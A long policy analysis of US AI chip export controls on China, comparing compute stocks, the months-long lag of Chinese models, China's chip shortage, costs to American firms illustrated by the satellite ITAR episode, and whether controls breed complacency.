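The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about three to seven months. The controls may therefore seem to be working when judged by computing power but not when judged by model performance. China's shortage of chips is most visible in a third measure, which is how much AI each country can run for customers and for its own research.

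### Counting chips

CSIS estimates that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million. It reached these totals mostly by adding up deliveries, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of the American chips, large AI laboratories and cloud companies had 13.3 million and smaller data-centre companies had about a million. China's total included 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million of the slower chips that Nvidia later designed for China, and 1.9 million Huawei processors.

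Some of these projected figures look too high. CSIS assumed Nvidia deliveries that Washington interrupted in April 2025. Its number for Huawei is also hard to reconcile with BIS's estimate to Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. But CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which by Grunewald's estimate provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

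A simple count of chips also ignores differences in speed. If the 1.9 million slower Nvidia chips were all H20s, together they could do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 285,000 H100s.

CSIS finds a far larger gap when it compares computing speeds. It credits five American laboratories with 8,840 exaflops at the end of 2024, about 30 times China's target of 300 exaflops for a national computing network by 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) This comparison exaggerates the American advantage. CSIS used the H100's top speed for low-precision arithmetic, which is about four times its 16-bit speed, and the Chinese target may assume higher precision. The network is also only part of China's computing power, and CSIS itself suspects that Beijing chose the target partly to mislead Washington.

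Rhodium Group forecasts a sixfold to twelvefold American advantage in 2027. This forecast is more useful because it compares computing power and includes all that Chinese firms can use. China is still far better equipped than most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that China and the United States together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI.

### Three months or seven

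*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability and finds the date when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now scored 368.

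The answer depends on the date used to measure China's lag. When Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on its own service on 23 October, the lag was 52 days. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. China looked almost level with the United States on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a related index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading American models at 53. Within six weeks, Fable 5.2 had widened the gap again.

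An average over several months is less sensitive to release dates. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Chinese companies also have closed models, but including them doesn't seem to change the gap much. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's best closed model that spring scored slightly below Moonshot's best open one.

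Tests of particular skills have often found longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed like the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put two earlier Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

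The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 that month measured how far the model got in an attack, rather than how many months it trailed. In the test on browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control, but it scored 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the margin of error is wide because the test had only 41 tasks.

Hacking scores can also reflect a developer's caution. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the model's weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

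There are two reasons to think the real gap in general ability is more than three months. Developers can train their models to do well on popular tests, so a model may be further behind on others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* points out that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, did worse on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 than an American model from July 2025. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If an American laboratory is three months from releasing a model, and Moonshot has nothing better in reserve, a public gap of three months is really six. But a Chinese laboratory could have an unreleased model too. CSIS expects China to conceal its progress, and thinks the United States might discover a major advance only a year or two later.

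### What Chinese companies can't do

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) suggests that publishing the weights made practical sense for a company short of computing capacity, since other companies could then run the model on their own chips. But this does little to help Chinese customers who need to run the model inside China, where everyone faces the same controls.

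Chinese executives have complained about the shortage for years. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, explained the effect on research at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said OpenAI could put a huge amount of computing power into the next generation of models, while his own team was stretched thin and used most of what it had to meet its delivery commitments. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told the same conference that the gap might be widening, even though China's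 open models had made people think it was closing.

The shortage seems real, although a laboratory that has fallen behind may find it convenient to blame its chips, and American companies run short of computing power too. These complaints come from several competing companies, some of which were talking to investors or Chinese colleagues rather than to Washington, and they fit the estimates of China's chip supply. The shortage probably hurts research more than the public scores suggest, because a laboratory with few spare chips can try fewer ideas before each big training run.

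The shortage hasn't stopped ordinary people from using AI. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China, about half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. That number is a poor measure of how much computing they used, since it counts someone who asked one question the same as a programmer who keeps several AI agents running all day. Use like the programmer's takes far more chips and also brings in much of the money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, largely thanks to coding and similar work. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the same tasks, so a Chinese company with such a model could be losing business mainly because it can't serve enough customers.

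Some Chinese analysts expect their country to do better at using AI than at training it. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms specialist whom Tao interviewed, thinks the gap between the best models could last "for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much, but that China could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available. Another analyst, Chen Jing, says chips from Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon can already handle much of the work of running models. But China still needs enough of those chips, and some companies had been counting on Nvidia's H200, which stopped arriving in November.

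Chinese models have also spread well beyond China. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar rates, although American patents rarely mention them, perhaps for legal or political reasons. Some of this work runs in American data centres. Use abroad gives Chinese developers influence, but it doesn't give China's own companies or armed forces more computing power.

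### Keeping up with fewer chips

China's models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from its stock of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for AI models doubles every six to ten months. A country with a sixth of the leader's computing power is about 2.6 doublings behind, so its models should trail by 16 to 26 months if only computing power mattered.

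DeepSeek is the best-known example of how efficiency can make up for limited hardware. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 16-bit ones, and wrote software to work around the H800's slow connections to other chips. The company reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to running its 2,048 H800s for 57 days, which would cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, though newspapers often gave it as the cost of the model.

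A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through problems step by step. An analysis on Epoch AI's list found that it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind the American frontier when it came out.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek has matched or nearly matched some American models with far less training compute. In May 2025 DeepSeek's updated R1, trained with about an eighth as much computing, slightly outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. xAI may have used 120 times as much computing for Grok 4 as DeepSeek did for V3.2 five months later, but Grok 4 scored only one point higher. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, so the ratio could be well off. Even so, the extra computing seems to have helped xAI release its model earlier more than it improved the model.

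The controls probably made Chinese laboratories more efficient. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power. But American companies can be just as efficient. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that took slightly more computing power to train than the updated R1 and scored almost as well.

DeepSeek's success is also weak evidence about strict controls, because it built V3 with chips that the first rule had failed to stop. Controls also take time to work, because a company can keep using the chips it already owns. If its stock stops growing while the computing needed for a leading model keeps doubling every six to ten months, chips that were just sufficient one year will provide between a quarter and just under half of what it needs the next.

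Moonshot's more recent success also depended on foreign chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Chinese laboratories have also learned from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' answers for training.

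Finally, comparing the best model in each country favours the country with fewer chips, because the comparison shows very little about whether that country has enough chips for other uses. China could give one laboratory enough chips for a very large training run, as CSIS expects, and still have too few to supply its hospitals, software companies and army.

### Would China have caught up anyway?

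In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025), a professor of computer engineering, argues that the controls failed. Kumar says that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, and that China can save money in other ways because its engineers, energy and infrastructure cost less. In Kumar's view, the controls have "barely slowed China down" and have lost American companies a huge market.

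The argument would be right if Chinese companies could buy more of the slower chips, but they often can't get enough of those either. Kumar also saw signs in late 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced models were levelling off. But AI progressed faster in 2026 than most forecasters had expected, so companies that can afford a great deal of computing still benefit from leading models.

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese laboratories, which are only a few months behind with a fraction of the computing power, would have caught up if they had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. This is plausible, but having plenty of chips isn't enough to put a company at the frontier. No export control limits Amazon's supply, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have started late or cared less about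 open models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, may also be an unusually good laboratory that would have gone further with more chips than Amazon did.

Both sides are making claims about what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. We can't learn much from the usual comparison of the American lead before and after the policy began, because almost the whole race between chatbots has taken place under the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules.

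The trend since then doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI measured an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is back to three. A steady lag means Chinese laboratories have been improving about as fast as American ones, but it doesn't show whether they would have improved faster with more chips. Differences in spending further complicate the comparison, since American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones on chips even if both could buy freely.

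The most informative evidence is how Chinese companies built their best models. Moonshot rented Nvidia chips abroad, and Alibaba's researchers complained that serving customers left them too little computing for experiments. We wouldn't expect either if the controls had made no difference. This suggests that the controls have delayed Chinese models, though the delay could be anywhere from a few months to more than a year. They have probably done much more to limit how much AI China can run.

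### What to look for in 2027

In November 2026 Chinese laboratories lost easy access to rented chips abroad, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200. OpenAI and Anthropic were also getting better at preventing distillation. If the controls have failed because chips hardly matter, China's lag behind the United States should stay at roughly three to four months in 2027 as Chinese laboratories switch to domestic chips and better software. If China has been keeping up mainly through foreign chips, the lag should grow to six months or more.

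Chinese AI development shows some early signs of slowing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned, partly because of American safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its foreign computing entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive no earlier than about July 2027. If no other Chinese model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro before then, the lag on Raschka's measure would exceed ten months.

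Other Chinese laboratories will probably release something better in the meantime. Z.ai has already responded to its delay with GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models with two to three trillion. The accounts of the delays also come from anonymous insiders, and a laboratory has reason to lower expectations before a difficult year.

Forecasts of the gap between American and Chinese AI tend to follow the latest news. In July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks". By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

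Even a much larger gap wouldn't prove that the chip controls caused it, because the crackdown on distillation began to take effect at about the same time and American laboratories may speed up. A fairer test would compare Chinese laboratories with each other. If those that relied on rented Nvidia chips fall behind those that train on chips they own in China, the likely cause is lost access to computing. If they all slow down together, the crackdown on distillation becomes a more likely explanation. The test also depends on enforcement, since a laboratory could keep using its foreign chips by spreading its work over many small data centres.

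## What controls cost the industry they protect

When a government stops a company from selling to a foreign customer, the company loses money it might have spent on its next product. The loss is especially harmful in industries with high fixed costs. If a chip costs $1 billion to design, the design adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip when the company sells 100,000, and $12,500 when it sells 80,000. The company then has to raise its price, accept a smaller profit or cut its research. This can happen even if the company is trying as hard as ever to stay ahead.

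### From lost sales to weaker companies

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a worst case, a "death spiral", in which lower revenue leads to less research, worse products and still lower revenue. China bought 31.4 per cent of the world's chips in 2022, and American companies supplied 53.4 per cent of those. American sales to China were therefore about a sixth of the world market, although the controls cover only the most advanced part of that trade. A very profitable company can also lose customers and still pay for its research, so lost sales don't always start the spiral.

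A lost sale can also strengthen a competitor, which can spread its own fixed costs over more customers. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that if American companies stopped selling chips to China altogether, they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean companies would gain about $21 billion, European Union companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion, Japanese companies $12 billion and Chinese companies $9 billion. Present controls are much narrower, but most of the lost sales in this scenario would go to allied countries, which is why American companies want allies to adopt the same rules.

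Some customers redesign their products to avoid American parts, a practice known as "design-out". A European manufacturer might do this because a single American component could give Washington a veto over where it sells the finished product. Once it has found and tested a replacement, it has little reason to switch back, even if Washington relaxes the rules.

### Satellites as weapons

From 1976 the United States generally treated commercial satellites as arms, and the State Department controlled their export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 the government moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's lighter rules for dual-use goods.

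That same year, a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, so engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American company, reviewed China's investigation. They had no licence to give advice about the rocket. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure, and officials worried that their advice could also improve Chinese missiles.

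A congressional committee investigated this and other transfers to China in the Cox Report. In 1998 Congress ordered satellites back under ITAR, effective March 1999. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the Commerce licence for the satellite had never covered. Congress had responded to a leak of rocket expertise by tightening the rules on satellites and their parts for every foreign buyer, including NATO allies.

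According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, manufacturers needed approval to discuss technical details with a customer, arrange insurance or advise the ground crew. They lost orders because of delays. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) describes an American company that waited so long for permission to bid on $50 million of electronics that the European buyer went to European and Japanese suppliers. In 2003 the satellite operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Astrium, a European company, instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin. Telesat, a Canadian operator, also turned to Astrium.

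In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites. These supposedly contained no American parts that needed an export licence, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets without US government approval. Meanwhile, the American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05.

### What the companies reported

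The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) surveyed 274 American space businesses and received 202 responses. Respondents reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006, an average of $588 million a year. That was about 1 per cent of their total sales but, according to Hoffner, 17 per cent of their foreign sales.

Most of the loss came from slow decisions, since the government refused fewer than 1 per cent of export licence applications. Allies bought 73 per cent of the industry's exports, and Washington almost never refused a licence to sell to them. American companies were therefore losing orders that their government would probably have approved. Compliance cost small suppliers almost 8 per cent of their foreign sales, compared with about 1 per cent for the main contractors.

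Companies' own spending on space research rose from $965 million in 2003 to $1.27 billion in 2006. But American manufacturers hadn't introduced a new satellite platform, the basic model they adapt for each customer, since 1999, while European manufacturers had introduced three in five years. Direct investment by European governments or weak demand for large satellites may explain some of that difference.

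A second survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), collected responses from 3,780 organisations, including 995 that exported space products or services under the controls. They estimated that they lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, a wide range because the survey asked them to choose from brackets. Even the upper figure is a smaller annual loss than the first survey found, although the second survey had far more respondents.

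The 2014 survey also contains direct evidence that controls can affect research. A hundred respondents said they had changed their research spending because of the rules, and one asked, "why develop products with limited customers?" Another said European buyers had asked local companies to design products similar to its own. Those companies could sell more widely, which lowered their costs, and they were now competing with it in the United States.

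Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to exaggerate their losses, but the 2007 figure left out contracts they never tried to win. The Space Review tried to include some of these when it estimated in 2006 that ITAR had cost American satellite manufacturers between $2.5 billion and $6 billion since 1999. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for reform, later claimed in a statement published by SpaceWar that the loss was $21 billion. At the 2007 survey's rate, losing that much would have taken about 36 years.

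### Did the rules cause the decline?

Hoffner disputes the claim that ITAR-free satellites pushed American companies out of the market. The American share was already returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR.

The timing also poses a problem for critics of the rules. The industry's statistics record revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order, so many of the satellites behind the high share of 1996–98 were ordered under the earlier arms rules. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite didn't appear in the figures until 2005, after most of the decline had already happened.

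Hoffner blames much of the decline on the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. A worldwide slump wouldn't by itself reduce one country's share, but this one hit American manufacturers particularly hard. In the late 1990s they had built most of the satellites for large low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. Both operators went bankrupt, and a planned rival, Teledesic, cancelled its network. The 2007 assessment shows how much the choice of satellites matters:

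| American share of | Before the 1999 change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |

Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator and are usually large and expensive. The American share of launches fell by 19 percentage points, or by 10 if the low-orbit networks are left out.

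The best-known ITAR-free satellite, the Spacebus 4000, turned out to contain American parts. A State Department investigation found that suppliers, including the New York company Aeroflex, had failed to get licences. By 2013 the satellite's manufacturer, which had become Thales Alenia Space, had given up the ITAR-free line. This weakens the claim that Europe had learned to do without American technology. But customers had bought the satellite believing it was free of American controls, which shows that they wanted to avoid those controls.

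Hoffner's recovery figure also has a weakness. The 2007 assessment used revenue statistics that included government satellites, and the American government buys most of its satellites from American companies. If the later figures also included them, the rise to 69 per cent could reflect Pentagon orders and wouldn't prove that American companies had won back foreign customers. The same problem affects the fall from 63 to 41 per cent, which critics of ITAR quoted for years.

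The ten-point fall in geostationary satellites is probably the best measure of the decline, and ITAR caused an unknown part of that fall. Together with the named contracts and the two surveys, the fall suggests that the rules cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year but did not come close to destroying the industry.

Much of that cost was avoidable. Congress cleared the way for reform in January 2013, and most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's rules on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce. The ban on sending them to China stayed, so Washington could have eased sales to allies years earlier without giving up the restriction it cared about most. The chip controls carry a similar risk. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to non-American customers in Singapore,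 Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and slow decisions could drive away customers that BIS does not want to refuse.

### What happens when a Chinese customer is listed

In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers had been added to the Entity List or one of two similar BIS lists. They matched the lists with a database of business relationships and found 156 affected suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022.

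In the 20 days after a listing, suppliers' shares lost an average of 2.5 per cent relative to what a standard financial model would have predicted from movements in the wider market. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156.

The $130 billion is a fall in market value, so it reflects what investors expected the companies to lose over many years, not annual lost sales. It covers many industries and more than a decade of listings, but CSIS's *Collateral Damage* wrongly attributes all of it to the chip controls of October 2022.

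Crosignani and colleagues compared suppliers that had a listed customer with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had none. After a listing, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to the other companies. Banks lent the affected suppliers less and charged them higher interest rates.

The suppliers lost more business than the law required. They dropped unlisted Chinese customers more often than before and signed up at least 60 per cent fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would resell goods to a listed company or be listed themselves. In the following three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries, while the listed Chinese companies found new suppliers.

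Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, found similar side effects from the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American companies also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

These studies are good evidence that controls reduce sales, but they don't show that the losses reduced research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in investment in buildings and equipment, and they didn't report research spending.

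### Research during the AI boom

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared chip companies' research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. It covered the 30 companies in a leading index of American-listed chip stocks and used their calls with investors to decide which ones the controls had affected.

After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 per cent at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent applications rose by 21 per cent at the affected companies and 12 per cent at the others. No executive at an affected company told investors that the listing had reduced innovation. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68 per cent at affected companies and 27 per cent at unaffected ones.

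The controls almost certainly didn't cause the larger increase. They covered AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $130 billion two years later. A company growing that fast can lose a large market and still spend much more on research. CSIS offers this explanation itself and warns against treating the results as a reason to expand controls indiscriminately.

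The comparison therefore doesn't show how much more the affected companies would have spent without the controls. A fairer one would compare AI chip companies that depended heavily on China with others that grew as fast but had few Chinese customers. Choosing companies that were in the index in September 2024 also favours successful ones. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with a death spiral, in which the affected companies would have cut their research.

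A boom also makes lost sales easier to replace. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, it can offer an American cloud company the chips that China is not allowed to buy. It loses much more on a product designed for China alone. When BIS required licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed. Its revenue that quarter was still $44 billion, 69 per cent higher than a year earlier. Satellite manufacturers could not replace lost sales as easily in the early 2000s, when they had too much capacity and too few orders. The same chip controls could damage research far more in a slump.

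Companies that make other kinds of chips can also suffer from China's response. In May 2023 China restricted purchases from Micron, an American memory company, after a security review. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls the review dubious and says the ban probably contributed to a 49 per cent fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. The ban's effect must have been limited, because the year ended in August and memory prices had collapsed well before the ban.

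### How long would China have kept buying?

Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, debated the controls with two CSIS specialists, Navin Girishankar and Matthew Borman, in *Back & Forth 5*. He argues that export controls by their nature hurt the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. He doubts that subsidies are a good remedy, because the money may go to inefficient companies such as Intel. He also thinks the controls reduce American leverage by making China more independent.

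Girishankar and Borman accept that companies lose sales but say the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. They worry that China could use foreign technology to catch up, replace its suppliers and then compete with American companies around the world. In their view, that would do far more harm than a few years without Chinese customers. They want allies to impose the same controls so that foreign companies can't pick up the lost sales.

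A CSIS report quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) similarly argues that if American companies could sell China their best nuclear submarines, they would make large profits at first, but China would copy the submarines as fast as it could.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the Chinese market would have lasted. Suppose an American company sells China $5 billion of machines a year. If China would have kept buying them indefinitely, a ban costs the company $5 billion in sales every year. If Chinese suppliers would have steadily taken over the market over five years anyway, the ban costs about $12.5 billion in total. Beijing's targets for replacing imports predate the controls, which supports the second assumption. But French spinners made little progress while they could buy cheap British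 yarn, so continued American sales might have slowed the Chinese suppliers and kept the market open longer.

Macchiavelli's estimates of lost revenue can't settle whether export controls protect a lead or breed complacency, because they cover only the three years after a listing. Girishankar and Borman say the controls have given the United States time, but concede that the time is valuable only if the country uses it to invest and innovate.

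## Whether protection makes the leader complacent

Export controls can give the United States more time to stay ahead, but that helps little if the country wastes it. Critics who expect it to do so often conflate four claims. American companies may invent less because the controls have removed a rival. The government may neglect research, talent and industry because it thinks the controls have dealt with China. Officials may assume that a rule is being enforced simply because it exists. Analysts may underrate Chinese companies because they expect little from anyone without the best chips. Each claim could be true without the others, and each problem has a different remedy.

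### Why a secure company might invent less

A company that replaces its own successful product gives up the profits from the old one. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) used this to argue that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than an inventor in a competitive industry.

Suppose a chip costs $60 to make, and buyers want 40 chips at a price of $60, 30 at $70 or 20 at $80. A monopolist does best at $80, where it earns $20 on each of 20 chips, or $400. An invention then cuts the cost to $40. The monopolist lowers its price to $70, sells 30 chips and earns $900, so the invention is worth $500 to it. In a competitive industry, the price would already have been $60, with no profit for anyone. An outside inventor could license the same invention to that industry for $20 a chip and collect $800, because the industry would still sell 40 chips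 at $60.

Arrow was writing about monopolies in markets that newcomers can't enter. He considered a temporary monopoly, won by one innovation and open to attack by the next, closer to competition. Nvidia fits that description better, since AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips. American export controls keep Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market but keep no competitor out of the American one, so they shelter Huawei rather than Nvidia.

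Arrow's result also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that it can be reversed for new products. In one of its models, a monopolist gains more from a new product than a company facing a rival would if the new product is better than the old one, as new AI chips usually are.

### Close races and lopsided ones

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. They studied 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by later citations, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Patenting peaked near the middle of the range of competition, where margins were about 5 per cent after the cost of capital.

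Their explanation is that companies at the same technological level innovate to escape competition. A company that has fallen behind has less reason to innovate, because strong competition would take away much of the profit it could make by catching up. Because innovation can also affect competition, Aghion and colleagues looked at changes in competition caused by privatisation, merger rulings and the European single market, and found the same curve. They also found it using research spending instead of patents, but they had too little data for that result to be statistically significant.

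The best theoretical argument that controls breed complacency is that the leader has less reason to hurry if a barrier turns a close race into a lopsided one. In the formal model, a company that is one step ahead doesn't innovate at all. If the barrier also shelters the follower's home market, as the chip controls do, the follower has more reason to catch up.

That last result, though, assumes that whenever the leader takes another step, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so the leader can never get two steps ahead. Export controls are supposed to prevent that copying. The theory also concerns companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with each other if every Chinese laboratory closed. Nvidia is harder to place on the curve. Its operating profit was more than 60% of revenue in the financial year ending in January 2025, far more than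 was typical of the British companies.

### Do safer drivers take more risks?

The economic theory of risk compensation, that drivers take more risks when their cars are safer, fits governments better. In the 1960s the United States required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found signs that drivers responded by taking more risks. Total deaths didn't fall, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*.

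Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests have found some offsetting.

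If officials behave like these drivers, controls will make them a little careless without cancelling the whole benefit. By the earlier arithmetic, carelessness wipes out the gain only if it slows the leader as much as the controls slow the target. But officials may stay careless for longer than drivers, who find out at once when they take a bend too fast. The Israeli army, for example, trusted the Gaza barrier for years before anyone tested it.

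The complacency theory applies only to people who feel protected. Nvidia loses customers under export controls, so its managers have little reason to feel protected by them, but a member of Congress who has just voted for the controls might feel protected.

### "A technological Maginot Line"

Critics were comparing export controls to the Maginot Line well before the chip controls. The phrase "technological Maginot Line" comes from *Beyond 'Fortress America'*, a January 2009 report by a National Research Council committee. The committee's chairmen, former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and John Hennessy, then president of Stanford, used the phrase for the government's lists of controlled technologies.

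Their main complaint was that the lists were always out of date. The government controlled computers that scored above 0.75 on its speed scale, measured in trillions of calculations a second. Anyone could reach about 1 trillion by following instructions from the internet to link eight PlayStation 3 processors. Officials added items easily but rarely removed them, and the people who kept the lists couldn't follow research in every field.

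Foreign governments also used the lists to decide what to invest in. A European programme set up in 2004 identified space components under American restrictions and planned to develop 18 of them in Europe, then 54 more. In the United States, some scientists avoided controlled fields because they feared they couldn't publish their results or hire the students they needed.

Most of this is a response to the burden of the controls rather than complacency. A scientist who leaves a field because of the paperwork would leave even if officials in Washington were very worried about China. The committee came closer to describing complacency when it warned that controls could stop the United States from noticing foreign progress. It quoted an earlier commission's view that "security comes from windows, not walls". A foreign army that buys American parts is easier to understand than one that makes its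 own, and American researchers learn a lot by working with foreign ones.

The panel didn't want to abolish export controls. It thought the Cold War lists had largely succeeded while they were short and tied to Soviet military needs, and it accepted that the United States could still act alone where American firms were the only suppliers or dominated the market. By that standard, it might well have approved of the October 2022 controls on AI chips, though it would have been less happy about how long some of them went without revision. According to FAS's *Export Controls Now Threaten National Security, Panel Says*, the panel wanted most controls outside weapons and other especially sensitive technology to lapse after a year unless officials could justify keeping them.

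### "Run faster"

The committee called the American strategy in the Cold War "run faster." The Soviet bloc had larger forces, so the United States paid for research to build better ones, while also keeping up an embargo. Fear of that rival led it to do both, so controls and research spending can rise together. This shared cause makes it harder to test today whether controls breed complacency. Fear of China helped produce both the chip controls and the subsidies for American factories, and the subsidies might have been larger without the controls.

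In recent years, "run faster" has become a slogan against controls. Kumar (2022) used it in *Chip bans on countries like China will hurt the U.S.*, nine days before the October rules came out. He argued that tripping an opponent is a poor way to win a race, and pointed out that the American share of the world's research spending had fallen from 69 per cent in 1960 to about 30 per cent. In May 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, wrote that American politicians were so fixated on slowing China that they had forgotten what made their own country a leader. It listed five bills in Congress that would tighten the controls.

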